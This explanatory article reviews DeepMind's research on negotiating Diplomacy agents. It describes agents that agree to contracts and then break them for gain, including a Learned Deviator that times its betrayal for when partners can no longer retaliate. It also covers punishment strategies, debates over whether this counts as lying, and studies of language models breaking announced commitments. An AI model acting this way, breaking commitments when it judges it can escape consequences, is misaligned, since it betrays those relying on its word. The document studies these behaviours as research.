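# DeepMind's Diplomacy research on honesty, broken agreements and punishment

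## The game, DeepMind's agents and how they make agreements

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game of conquest set in Europe before the First World War. Allan Calhamer designed it in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. Before each turn, the players talk in private and make whatever deals they like. They then reveal their moves simultaneously, and the rules don't require anyone to keep a promise. Researchers have written programs to play the game since the 1980s. The programs were weak for decades, then began to improve sharply in 2019 at a version of the game without talking.

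In December 2022 a team from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave programs of this kind a way to make agreements with one another. Their paper, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), measured how much the agreements help, how much a program gains by breaking them, and how much of that gain punishment removes.

### The rules

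The board is a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centers. Each player runs one of seven powers (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) and starts with three or four supply centers and the same number of units, which are armies or fleets. At the end of each game year, a player with more centers than units may build new units, and a player with fewer must disband some. A player who holds 18 centers, a majority, wins outright. If nobody reaches 18, the surviving players can agree to a draw.

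Each year has two rounds of movement. In each round, every player writes one order for each of their units. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) lists four kinds of order: hold the province, move to a neighboring one, support another unit, or convoy an army across water. All orders take effect at the same time. There are no dice, so the next position depends entirely on the seven players' orders.

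All units have equal strength and only one can occupy a province, so support is central to the game. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) illustrates this with a fight over Paris. Red has a unit in Burgundy, Blue has one in Gascony, and both order their units into Paris. Neither gets in because the two sides are equally strong. If Red also has a unit in neighbouring Picardy and orders it to support the move from Burgundy, Red has two units against one and takes Paris. Blue's best defence would be to attack Picardy, because a unit under attack can't give support.

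The supporting unit may belong to another player. If the unit in Picardy had been Green's, Red would have had to ask Green for help beforehand, and would have learned only at the reveal whether Green gave it. Each player starts with three or four units against six rivals who have about as many each, so such help is hard to do without. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) describes the game as designed so that no player can win alone. But only one player can reach 18 centers, so partners are also rivals from the first turn. When one player pulls ahead, the others commonly team up to force a draw.

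Negotiation in Diplomacy is a pure case of what game theorists call "cheap talk", communication that is not binding and does not directly affect payoffs. In the standard game, Press Diplomacy, players negotiate in private. In No-Press Diplomacy, they cannot negotiate. As Kramár and colleagues point out, the two games are otherwise identical, so a conversation matters only if it leads a player to write a different order.

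### The player underneath

A program for Diplomacy can't check every option. A unit has about 26 legal orders on average, and the number of combinations multiplies with each additional unit. Anthony and colleagues estimate that all players' orders can form between 10^21 and 10^64 legal combinations on a single turn. In chess, a player has fewer than 100 legal moves per turn.

Paquette and colleagues got around this by training a neural network, DipNet, to imitate human players. It learned from a collection of more than 150,000 human games to predict what a person would order in a given position. DipNet easily beat the older programs, which followed hand-written rules. Paquette and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and adjusts itself according to the results, but this did little to make DipNet stronger.

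In 2020, a DeepMind team built a working agent with two neural networks. The policy network takes a board position and gives the probability of each action, where an action is a full set of orders for one player's units. The value network takes a position and estimates each player's chance of winning from there. Both networks first learn to imitate human games, and a procedure called Sampled Best Response then improves them.

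When it is player *i*'s turn to choose, the procedure draws a batch of candidate actions from the policy. It also draws a batch of possible replies, each consisting of one action for every other player. It plays each candidate against each set of replies, looks at the position that results, and asks the value function how good that position is for *i*. A candidate's score is the average over all the replies:

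score(*c*) = (1/*B*) × [V_i(position after *c* and reply 1) + … + V_i(position after *c* and reply *B*)]

The agent plays the candidate with the highest average. Every candidate is tested against the same *B* replies, so none can score higher just by drawing easier ones. The method looks only one turn ahead and relies on the value function to estimate the rest of the game. It can also miss a brilliant move if the policy gives that move such a low probability that it never appears among the candidates.

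To train the agent, Anthony and colleagues had it play many games with moves chosen in this way, fitted new networks to predict those moves and the results, and repeated the cycle with the new networks. They tried several variants and judged Fictitious Play Policy Iteration 2 (FPPI-2) the strongest. It simulates its opponents with networks from randomly chosen earlier rounds of training, which keeps it from learning only how to beat its latest version.

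DeepMind tested FPPI-2 in games that seated one agent of one kind with six of another. A win scored 1 point, and if a game reached its time limit of about 80 game years, the survivors split the point. Seven equal players would average 14.3% each. One FPPI-2 agent scored 19.4% against six copies of DipNet, while one DipNet agent scored 0.8% against six FPPI-2 agents.

The new agent clearly won, but the two results are oddly lopsided, since a much stronger player among six weaker ones did only somewhat better than average. Another variant, FPPI-1, scored 26.4% in the same seat, though it lost to FPPI-2 when the two met directly. A player's results in Diplomacy depend heavily on its opponents. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) at Facebook's AI laboratory reported a starker case with an agent that had never seen a human game. Six copies of it easily beat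 a lone agent trained on human data, but a single copy playing against six of those human-trained agents did worse than they did. They concluded that the game has more than one stable style of play, and that a style that succeeds against copies of itself can fail against other styles. The 2022 experiments all use tables of closely related programs, so their results may not hold against different opponents.

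The 2020 agents were also seriously vulnerable to opponents that could predict their moves. Anthony and colleagues built opponents to exploit them, using Sampled Best Response with the target's own policy as the source of predictions. The strongest of these won 48% of games against six copies of its target, more than three times an equal share, without any communication. Knowing what other players are likely to do is a large advantage in Diplomacy, and agreements are one way to get that information.

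Stronger silent players have appeared since. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model to play No-Press Diplomacy, where it outplays Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that lets any language model play with full conversation and no special training. The base player's absolute strength matters less for the 2022 study, though, because Kramár and colleagues gave the same policy and value networks and the same move-selection procedure to the agents that could negotiate and the agents that could not. They trained the networks by imitation and then reinforcement learning, and froze them before adding negotiation. Any difference in win rate between the two kinds of agent must therefore come from negotiation.

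### Contracts

The agents do not converse in English. They agree on contracts, and a contract is a restriction on what each side may do on the coming turn. Write A_i for the set of all actions open to player *i*. A contract between *i* and *j* is a pair

D = (R_i, R_j)

where R_i is the part of A_i that *i* may still choose from, and R_j is the same for *j*. Any action outside R_i violates the contract. In one illustration, Red may not move its unit in Ruhr to Burgundy and must move its unit in Piedmont to Marseilles, while Green must move its unit in Brest to Gascony. Both remain free to do as they please with everything else.

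To predict what a player under contract will do, the program takes the policy network's probabilities, sets those of forbidden actions to zero, and scales up the rest so that they again sum to one. The program can then sample actions from this restricted policy just as it did from the original.

Kramár and colleagues tried two protocols, or sets of rules for reaching a contract. In the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract available is a peace. Under a peace with *j*, player *i* may not move into a province that *j*'s units occupy, may not enter or stay in a supply center that *j* owns, and may not help anyone else do these things. Each player decides separately whether to propose peace to each of the other six, and two players have a contract only if both propose it. A player can be at peace with several others at once, and may then choose only actions that all of its contracts permit.

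In the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract specifies one complete action for each side, so R_i and R_j each contain a single action. Every player first proposes one contract to each of the others. Every player then picks one contract from all those that involve it, up to six that it proposed and six that it received. Two players have an agreement only if they pick the same contract. In the experiments, a player could also signal that it would accept either of the two contracts between itself and a given partner. If both partners did so but ranked the two contracts differently, the program chose between them at random.

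Under Propose-Choose, a player ends up with at most one partner per turn. Players compete for partners, so a greedy proposal will probably lose to someone else's fairer one. These contracts specify exact moves, so they can commit Green's unit in Picardy to support Red's move to Paris, whereas a peace only rules out attacks.

### Finding a deal worth making

An agent uses a method called Restriction Simulation Sampling to decide whether to propose a peace contract. It simulates the coming turn many times with everyone unrestricted and averages its own estimated chance of winning. Then it does the same with itself and the potential partner under the restricted policies. If the average is higher with the contract, it proposes peace.

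The second set of simulations reuses the first set's actions and redraws only those that would have broken the peace, so the difference between the two averages comes almost entirely from the contract rather than from chance. The method assumes that no other pair of players is making a deal on the same turn, which is often false when many players are negotiating.

Agreeing on exact moves is harder because any action for one side can pair with any action for the other, which makes the number of possible contracts enormous. The agent handles this with a method called Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling. It samples many candidate actions for itself and the potential partner, ranks them by a weighted sum of the two players' values, and keeps a short list for each player. The partner's value gets less weight, but it is included because a partner would accept few purely selfish moves. The agent then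 pairs every action on one list with every action on the other and estimates by simulation what each pair would be worth to both players.

That leaves the question of which deal to propose. The best one for the proposer is no use if the partner turns it down. Kramár and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard answer from game theory. Let d_i and d_j be the two players' values under a deal, and let q_i and q_j be what they would get with no deal between them. The solution picks the deal with the largest product of gains:

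(d_i − q_i) × (d_j − q_j)

with any loss counted as zero, so a deal that leaves one side worse off, or no better off, scores nothing.

In an invented example, two players each have a 0.14 chance of winning if they make no deal. One possible contract would raise both chances to 0.18. Another would raise the first player's to 0.20 and the second's to 0.16. Both contracts give a total of 0.36, but the agents compare the products of the two players' gains over making no deal. The even contract scores 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 and the uneven one 0.06 × 0.02 = 0.0012, so the agents prefer the even contract.

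There are more principled reasons for using the product. Choosing the deal with the highest product never means passing over one that would make both players better off, and it treats the two sides alike if their possibilities are alike. The ranking of deals also doesn't depend on the units in which each player's value is measured, since doubling all of one player's numbers doubles every score. In practice, the product is useful to these agents because it favors balanced proposals, which a partner is likely to accept.

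The weak point in the example is the 0.14, because a player who fails to reach a deal with one neighbor can still sign with somebody else. Negotiation textbooks call this fallback the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The agents estimate it by simulating bargaining among all the players. They start with each player's value if nobody makes a deal, work out the deal each pair would choose, raise a player's fallback if a third player offers something better, and repeat. Each round moves the estimates only part of the way toward the new values, since otherwise the simulated players could flip back and forth between partners.

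In the same invented example, suppose the first player could get 0.17 from a contract with a third player, which becomes its new fallback. The even deal now scores 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004 and the uneven one scores 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006, so the uneven deal ranks higher. The player with a good alternative gets better terms, much as it would among people.

Using these estimates, the agent proposes the highest-scoring deal to each of the other players. When choosing a deal, it scores the contracts on offer in the same way. Among the partners with whom a mutually beneficial deal is available, it chooses the one whose best deal is most favorable to the agent.

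### How much agreements help when everyone keeps them

A Baseline Negotiator is an agent that negotiates by either method and always honors the resulting contracts. Without a contract, it plays exactly like the corresponding agent that doesn't negotiate. When it has a contract, it restricts its own moves as agreed and assumes, when it simulates the turn, that its partner will do the same. Even a peace contract, which doesn't require either side to help the other, therefore lets the agent plan without guarding against the attacks the contract rules out.

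Kramár and colleagues measured win rates over 10,000 games in which one to six players were Baseline Negotiators and the rest were silent agents. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators under both protocols, as expected, because a lone negotiator has no other agent to make agreements with.

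These ratios can be converted into win rates. Only one player can win, so six negotiators can't average more than one sixth of the wins each, or 16.7%. If the factor of 2.49 belongs to the table with six negotiators, and the seven players' win rates add up to one, then each negotiator wins about 15.6% of the time and the one silent agent about 6.3%. An equal share would be 14.3%, so each negotiator is a little over one percentage point above it and the silent agent is eight points below. On this arithmetic, the ratio is large mostly because the silent agent does so badly when it is the only player left out.

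The gap between the two protocols is harder to interpret. Kramár and colleagues attribute it to the exact joint moves that Propose-Choose allows. That seems right but incomplete, because the experiment changed the type of contract along with the protocol. They accept that something other than a peace agreement might do better under Mutual Proposal. The Propose-Choose negotiators also had a small advantage because they excluded the silent agents from consideration, so they never wasted their one choice on a partner that could not answer.

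The basic finding still looks solid. Both kinds of agent use the same networks and pick moves in the same way, the sample is large, and even a simple promise not to attack produces a sizable advantage. But the finding depends on agents being unable to break a contract once they have made it, which the rules of Diplomacy do not guarantee.

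## What an agent gains by breaking an agreement

Baseline Negotiators keep their contracts because they are programmed to. In a second set of experiments, Kramár and colleagues removed this restriction for some of the players. These agents could agree to a contract and then write orders that violated it, as human players of Diplomacy can.

DeepMind's researchers built two agents that can break agreements, the Simple Deviator and the Conditional Deviator. Both propose and accept contracts exactly as a Baseline Negotiator does, so other players can't distinguish them from one during a negotiation. They behave differently only afterwards, when they choose their moves.

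### How the Deviators choose their moves

The Simple Deviator plays as if no contract existed, which Bachrach and Kramár describe as forgetting the contract. It runs Sampled Best Response on its full policy, including the actions it agreed to avoid, and simulates its partner as equally free. It does not aim to break the contract, and it keeps the contract if the move it chooses happens to be allowed. That should be more likely with a peace contract than with a Propose-Choose contract, which permits only one set of orders.

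The Conditional Deviator does use the contract, but as information about its partner. It first simulates the coming turn many times on the assumption that every partner will comply. It then draws candidate actions from its own full policy, scores each against those simulated turns, and notes the best one, *c*. Next it draws a second batch, this time only from actions that all its contracts permit, and notes the best of those, *c′*. The rule is:

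play *c* if score(*c*) > score(*c′*); otherwise play *c′*

Suppose, in an invented example, that Green has agreed to use its unit in Picardy to support Red's move from Burgundy to Paris. Red is a Conditional Deviator, and it estimates its chance of winning at 0.17 if it makes the agreed move. But Green also owns Belgium, which is empty and borders both Burgundy and Picardy. Green's unit in Picardy will be supporting the attack on Paris, so Red could move into Belgium unopposed, and it estimates its chance of winning after that at 0.19. Red therefore breaks the contract. It would also break it if the second estimate were 0.171, because the rule has no minimum gain.

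The value function depends only on the board position, so the score reflects Green's loss of Belgium but not the possibility that Green might refuse to deal with Red again.

### How often the Deviators won

Kramár and colleagues filled one to six seats with Deviators and the rest with Baseline Negotiators, and measured win rates over 10,000 games under both protocols. They report the Deviator advantage, the average win rate of the Deviators divided by that of the Baseline Negotiators. The Simple Deviator significantly outperformed the Baseline Negotiators, and the Conditional Deviator won two or three times as often as they did.

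In the paper's introduction, Kramár and colleagues write that even deviators using "simple algorithms" win almost three times as often as peers that never break a contract. Despite the word "simple", this figure almost certainly refers to the Conditional Deviator, because in the results section they give a twofold to threefold figure for that agent and no number for the Simple Deviator. They don't specify a protocol in either place, so it would be wrong to quote the figure as the result for peace contracts or for exact joint moves in particular.

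With a ratio of two or three, a player's win rate still depends on how many Deviators are in the game. The figures below are calculated from the ratio, assuming the seven win rates add up to one, and are not measured results.

| Deviators in the game | Deviator advantage | Each Deviator wins | Each Baseline Negotiator wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 6 | 2 | 15.4% | 7.7% |
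| 6 | 3 | 15.8% | 5.3% |

A lone Deviator with an advantage of three wins a third of its games, more than double the equal share of 14.3%. Six Deviators with the same advantage each gain only about 1.5 percentage points over that share, because there is only one other player to exploit.

As long as the Deviator's advantage is above one for every mix of players, a Baseline Negotiator facing any Deviators wins less than an equal share of games, and a Deviator facing any Baseline Negotiators wins more. A person choosing between the two programs would therefore do better with the Deviator, whatever the other six players ran. But if all seven chose it, each would win 14.3% of games, the same as if everyone kept their contracts. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who betray each other both end up worse off than two who cooperate. Win rates in Diplomacy can't show such a loss, because they always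 add up to the same total.

The size of the gain also depends heavily on the agent's partners. A Baseline Negotiator does not change its behavior after a breach, so a Deviator can cheat the same partner turn after turn. People are less forgiving. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) collected 17,289 messages from human games of Diplomacy. In one game, Russia broke two promises in a row and was soon defeated. The other players took its excuses and apologies for further lies. Because the twofold to threefold advantage comes from playing with partners who never learn, it is closer to the maximum for this way of playing than to a typical gain.

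### Why a partner's next move is worth so much

Unlike a chess player, a Diplomacy player has to choose an action without first seeing the opponents' moves, so the action needs to do reasonably well against many possible moves. An action that is excellent against one possibility but poor against the rest gets a mediocre average score.

A contract removes many of those replies. Suppose that without the agreement, Green's unit in Picardy would go back to Belgium half the time. When it did, it would meet Red's unit with equal strength, neither would get in, and Red's chance of winning would be 0.13. Red's chance of winning after ordering the move to Belgium would then average (0.19 + 0.13) / 2 = 0.16, which is less than the 0.17 from keeping the deal. The agreement makes the attack worthwhile for Red because it commits Green to using the unit elsewhere.

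Under Propose-Choose, a Baseline Negotiator whose contract names a single action plays that action without further calculation, so its partner has complete information about the orders it will write. Even the opponents that Anthony and colleagues built to exploit their 2020 player had only the probabilities of its moves.

The Deviator learns less about its partner's orders from a peace agreement. But the partner expects the Deviator to keep the peace, so it may leave a border unguarded where the Deviator is about to attack.

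The Simple Deviator also benefits from that mistake, because its partner holds back and leaves gaps whether or not the Deviator expects it to. But it can't aim for those gaps, and it wastes good deals because it plans without counting on the support its partner has promised. These two differences probably explain why the Conditional Deviator does so much better. The Conditional Deviator's weakness is that it assumes partners comply, which is always true of Baseline Negotiators but often false of other Deviators. In a game with six Deviators, most of its possible partners are Deviators that may break the contract themselves.

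### Broken commitment, lie or deception

Kramár and colleagues use "honesty" in their title and describe peers who make "false promises". Bachrach and Kramár call the Baseline Negotiators honest. It is less clear whether the Deviators are dishonest, because the word can mean several things.

The simplest of them is a broken commitment, in which an agent agrees to do something and then doesn't do it. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a study of Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero, detects broken commitments by checking whether a player's final orders include an action the player agreed to. The test doesn't require knowing what the player was thinking. Both Deviators clearly break commitments in this sense.

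A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. The traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) adds that the speaker must intend the listener to believe it. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, leaves intentions out. A contract is a promise about the future, so the relevant belief is about what the speaker will do. Marsili (2016), in *Lying by promising*, concludes that a promise is a lie only if the speaker intends not to keep it or believes he won't.

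Neither Deviator fits that description. Each chooses its move after the contract is in place, and has no plan to break the contract while it is negotiating. The Deviators negotiate by the Baseline Negotiator's methods, which value a contract on the assumption that both sides will keep it. So when a Deviator agrees to a contract, its only prediction about its own conduct is that it will comply. That prediction is often wrong, but the agent isn't asserting anything that its own calculations contradict.

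For the question of whether deception pays, deception means causing a false belief in order to gain by it. (Sobel does not require a gain, and calls the profitable kind a bluff.) The partner does form something like a false belief, since it plans its turn around moves that the Deviator will not make. But the Simple Deviator does not plan to mislead anyone or take its partner's mistake into account. The Conditional Deviator comes closer to deception because it works out how to profit from a partner it expects to comply, but it does not make the contract in order to put the partner in that position.

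The Deviators look for contracts that would be valuable to keep, and only then calculate that breaking them is better still. A program designed to deceive would look from the start for contracts it could gain by breaking, such as one that draws Green's unit away from Belgium. It would presumably win even more often against Baseline Negotiators, so the 2022 results do not measure how much an agent could gain from planned deception.

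One can reasonably argue that the Deviators are dishonest anyway, because their partners rely on the agreement and lose by it. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, describes a view on which breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints, and on that view the promiser's earlier state of mind is not the main issue. Sobel's account of damage also supports the argument. He calls a message damaging if the sender could have sent another that would have led the receiver to a better decision. A Deviator could have declined the contract, and its partner would then have stayed on guard.

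Wongkamjan and colleagues also use the broader word, "deception". In one of their examples, Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then moves to Denmark to defend against France without telling England. They accept that Germany may not have meant to deceive, but count this as deception because England might have acted on the agreement.

The better argument, though, is about the Conditional Deviator's standing rule. A person who made promises freely but was ready to break any of them for the slightest gain would not seem sincere, even without a plan to break a particular one. It is hard to see why a program with that rule built in should be considered more sincere.

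Baseline Negotiators take every contract at face value, so the Deviators can't be defended on the grounds that everyone in Diplomacy knows promises are worthless. That defense may excuse experienced human players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case from the philosopher Thomas Carson, in which two cynical negotiators routinely misstate their positions and each knows that the other does. On Carson's account, neither is lying, because neither guarantees the truth of what they say.

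"Broken commitment" is nonetheless the more accurate term for what DeepMind measured, because it covers both Deviators without implying that either planned the breach. The distinction can matter in practice, since someone who inspected a Deviator's calculations during a negotiation would find no plan to break the agreement.

Later experiments with language models show that the label "lie" can cover both planned breaches and changes of mind. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, applies it to any departure from an announced action, even though the researchers, not the models, chose the announcements. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had models write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act, to separate breaches already in the plan from changes of mind. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, more than 90% of GPT-5.2's breaches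 were in its plan, but in a game where one player must volunteer to take a loss for the group, only 4.5% were. The plan is only text that the model produces, and may not reflect how it reaches a decision.

The restaurant game also shows that breaking a commitment doesn't have to hurt anyone. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents and Llama-4-Maverick agents both went back on nearly all of their announcements. The GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, which left everyone with a payoff of 2.00. The Llama agents announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones, and their payoff was 2.99.

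*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, draws the same distinctions in its criticism of Cicero. It accuses Cicero of breaking deals, telling outright lies, and making commitments it never intended to keep. The last two charges are more serious than any that could be made against the Deviators, which broke their deals without having planned to.

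## How punishment changes the gain

The Conditional Deviator won two or three times as often as Baseline Negotiators, which kept trusting it after every breach. To test how much of that advantage remains when partners react, Kramár and colleagues built two more agents, the Binary Negotiator and the Sanctioning Agent. Both play exactly like Baseline Negotiators until someone breaks a contract with them. After each turn, they check whether their partner's orders were among the actions the contract allowed. If not, they change how they treat that partner for the rest of the game.

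The designers wrote this response into both agents rather than having them learn it, and nothing the offender does later can undo it. Only the wronged player responds. The other five players go on dealing with the offender as before, because the agents have no shared record of who has broken a contract.

### Refusing to deal and hitting back

A Binary Negotiator stops making agreements with the offender. Under Mutual Proposal it never again proposes peace to that player, and under Propose-Choose it never again picks a contract with them. Otherwise it keeps trying to win and makes no special effort to attack the offender.

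Bachrach and Kramár call this a mild reaction, but it stops a Deviator from knowing its partner's moves in advance, which made breaking contracts so profitable. The Deviator can profit from a Binary Negotiator's trust on only one turn per game.

A Sanctioning Agent also tries to make the offender lose. Once player *j* has broken a contract with Sanctioning Agent *i*, the agent stops ranking its actions by its own chance of winning, V_i, alone. It chooses the action with the highest average value of

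V_i − αV_j

The number α sets how much weight the agent gives to hurting *j*. With α at zero, the agent plays like a Baseline Negotiator, and with a very large α it would ruin *j* however much that damaged its own position. Kramár and colleagues used α = 1, which gives equal weight to hurting *j* and to the agent's own success.

In an invented example, Red has broken a contract with Green and now has a good position. Green can play the orders that are best for itself or those that do Red the most damage.

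| Green's orders | Green's chance | Red's chance | Other five combined | Green's chance minus Red's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for Green | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.59 | −0.09 |
| Punish Red | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.04 |

A Baseline Negotiator would play the first set of orders. A Sanctioning Agent would play the second, giving up 0.02 of its own chance of winning to lower Red's by 0.15. It would make the same choice with any α above 0.02/0.15, or about 0.13. At α = 1, it would give up any amount below 0.15 to lower Red's chance by the same 0.15.

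The 0.17 that Green and Red lose between them goes to the five bystanders, because the seven chances add up to one. For the same reason, if V_rest is the combined chance of everyone except *i* and *j*, then

V_i − V_j = 2V_i + V_rest − 1

So a Sanctioning Agent that punishes one offender chooses the same moves as an agent that maximizes its own chance of winning plus half the bystanders' combined chance, V_rest. If the bystanders have no chance left, V_rest is zero and the agent simply plays to win. It also simply plays to win if all six opponents have broken contracts with it, because subtracting all six of their chances doesn't single out any of them.

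A Sanctioning Agent, which never breaks a contract itself, also uses the altered score in negotiation, to decide whether to propose peace and which Propose-Choose contract to accept. It may therefore favor a deal with a third player partly because the deal hurts the offender.

### Results against Conditional Deviators

Kramár and colleagues ran games with one to six Conditional Deviators and filled the remaining seats with either Binary Negotiators or Sanctioning Agents. The results followed the same pattern under both protocols.

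Refusing to deal greatly reduced the Deviators' advantage, and in some mixes of players the Binary Negotiators won more often than the Deviators. When there were only a few Binary Negotiators, the Deviators could still win more often, but by a much smaller margin than against Baseline Negotiators.

Sanctioning had a stronger effect. When a game had one, two or three Deviators, leaving Sanctioning Agents in the majority, a Deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent. Kramár and colleagues don't report a general reversal for games with four or more Deviators.

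The number of Deviators probably matters so much for two reasons. First, a lone Deviator that breaks contracts at every opportunity can end up with six enemies, while six Deviators face only one potential punisher. Second, Deviators don't hold breaches against each other, so six of them can go on making agreements among themselves after they have all cheated a single Binary Negotiator, which has nobody left to deal with.

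These results show that retaliation can make a habitual contract-breaker lose, but not that it deters anyone. A Conditional Deviator doesn't account for later punishment, so it provokes its partners early in the game and then does worse for the rest of it without changing its behavior. To test deterrence, Kramár and colleagues needed an agent that could adjust to being punished.

### An agent that waits

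That agent is the Learned Deviator. A defensive agent never makes another agreement with a player who has cheated it, so the Learned Deviator can cheat each partner only once and has to decide when. On each turn when it has a contract, it calculates two numbers.

The immediate gain, φ, is the difference between the two scores that a Conditional Deviator compares, for its best action overall and its best action within the contract:

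φ = score(*c*) − score(*c′*)

The partners' power to retaliate is

ψ = min(V_j, 1 − V_i − V_j)

Here *i* is the Learned Deviator and *j* is its contract partner with the best chance of winning. V_i and V_j are their estimated chances of winning from the position after *i* plays *c*, and 1 − V_i − V_j is the combined chance of everyone else.

The agent keeps every contract until the first turn when φ is above one threshold and ψ is below another. From then on, it plays as a Conditional Deviator.

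V_j is in the formula because a player with a poor chance of winning usually has few units, or badly placed ones, and can't do much damage. If even the strongest partner is weak, breaking a contract is fairly safe. The formula also includes the combined chance of everyone else because, when that is close to zero, *j* is the only serious rival and already has every reason to bring *i* down, so a grudge adds little. This agrees with the earlier algebra, in which a Sanctioning Agent plays much as it would anyway when V_rest is near zero.

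Suppose Red is the Learned Deviator and has a 0.55 chance of winning, Green has a 0.40 chance, and everyone else has 0.05 between them. Green is strong, but ψ is only 0.05. Early in the game, these chances might be 0.19, 0.14 and 0.67, which would make ψ 0.14. Red could be punished much more effectively in the early position, even though Green is far weaker there.

Kramár and colleagues chose the two thresholds by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best. For each combination, they ran more than 40,000 games with one Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents. The Learned Deviator's learning consists only of choosing these thresholds, since the neural networks stayed frozen. The results below are for the best thresholds under each protocol.

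| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn on which it broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a break | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of games with a break that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

This advantage is much smaller than the Conditional Deviator's advantage over Baseline Negotiators. If the seven win rates add up to one, a 1.7% advantage means the Learned Deviator wins about 14.5% of games and each Sanctioning Agent about 14.3%. The Learned Deviator would then win roughly two more games per thousand than an equal share.

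Even this may be partly luck. Over 40,000 games with a single winner each, chance can move the ratio by nearly three percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. The best result in a grid also tends to be a lucky one. More games, or games that end in shared wins, would narrow the margin of error, but the safest reading is that the best Learned Deviator did about as well as the agents it played against.

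A more flexible program might gain more than the Learned Deviator, whose small advantage is the most that a program with only two thresholds could achieve. After it first breaks an agreement, the Learned Deviator is ready to cheat every partner for the slightest gain. But only the wronged player retaliates, so a more flexible program could betray one weak partner and keep dealing honestly with the rest.

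Keeping 99.8% of contracts is impressive, and Kramár and colleagues fairly describe the agents' communication as almost entirely truthful. But the figure overstates how far a partner can rely on the agent when it matters, because most contracts cover turns on which the agent has little to gain by breaking them or too much to lose. The few contracts it breaks are those where it expects to gain the most by doing so.

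### Does breaking a contract win the game?

The Learned Deviator won more than half of the games in which it broke a contract, compared with about one in seven overall. This comparison is a misleading measure of how much a late betrayal helps, because the agent breaks a contract only when it has a lot to gain and its partners can't do much about it, and a player in that position is usually winning already. Measuring the effect would require replaying the same positions with the contract kept.

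The overall win rate gives some idea of what such a test would show. The Learned Deviator plays exactly as the six Sanctioning Agents do until it first breaks a contract, so if it never broke one, it would win 14.3% of games. Under Mutual Proposal it wins about 14.5%, so all its breaks together add about 0.2 percentage points.

How much each broken agreement helped the agent depends on how many games had one. If 1 game in 20 did, breaking an agreement raised the agent's chance of winning those games by about 4 percentage points, from 49% to 53%. If only 1 in 100 did, it raised the chance by about 21 points, from 32% to 53%. Either way, the agent was already much more likely to win than an average player before it broke an agreement.

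Kramár and colleagues find it striking that people play Diplomacy in a similar way, keeping their promises until one crucial break late in the game. Their explanation is that the game rewards breaking an agreement when the victim would struggle to respond, and that both people and programs discover this. For human play, they cite *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015), a study of 249 online games. In one of these, Austria had been a good ally to Germany for most of the game. When Germany proposed a joint plan, Austria accepted warmly and then immediately invaded.

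The parallel is only partial, because Niculae and colleagues also found that older friendships were less likely to end. A two-season friendship had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for one that had lasted ten seasons or more. These figures measure the age of a friendship, not how late in the game a betrayal came.

People who went on to betray a friend also gave a slight warning, by expressing more positive sentiment than players in similar friendships that lasted. The Learned Deviator gives no such warning, because it negotiates the same way whether or not it is about to break the contract. A partner with the same networks could still estimate φ and ψ and refuse to sign when the temptation was high, though neither of DeepMind's defensive agents does this.

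### Would the punishers keep punishing?

Late breaks are a familiar problem in theories of cooperation. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) explain in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that when two players know how many times they will meet, both betray in the last round because nobody can punish them afterwards. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. In *Vote-Left* (2026), an analysis of a voting strategy for the party game The Traitors, the threat of a later vote against rule-breakers also fails if breaking the rule decides the game at once, because nobody can then punish it.

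The Learned Deviator's games lasted an average of 17 to 19 turns after it broke an agreement, so its partners had time to retaliate. But by then they were mostly too weak to do so, or were already doing all they could to stop it.

Axelrod and Hamilton avoid the last-round problem by assuming that after each meeting there is some probability *w* of another. This can make cooperation fully stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that two cooperators get 1 point each per round, two defectors get nothing, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Continued cooperation is worth

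1 + *w* + *w*² + … = 1/(1 − *w*)

and a betrayal is worth 2 points now and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore at least as good whenever *w* is one half or more.

The threat is also believable. Once both players expect defection, defecting is the best that either can do, so a player loses nothing by carrying out the punishment. A Sanctioning Agent's threat is less believable. In the example above, Green had to give up 0.02 of its own chance of winning to punish Red, and it would not do so if it cared only about winning. Sanctioning Agents carry out the punishment because their designers changed their goal.

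Kramár and colleagues therefore asked what might happen if the agents could learn to behave differently. They considered Sanctioning Agents that also break contracts, and the incentive to stop sanctioning when doing so hurts the agent's own position. They conclude that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only at a "near-equilibrium". In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but here a player can gain slightly.

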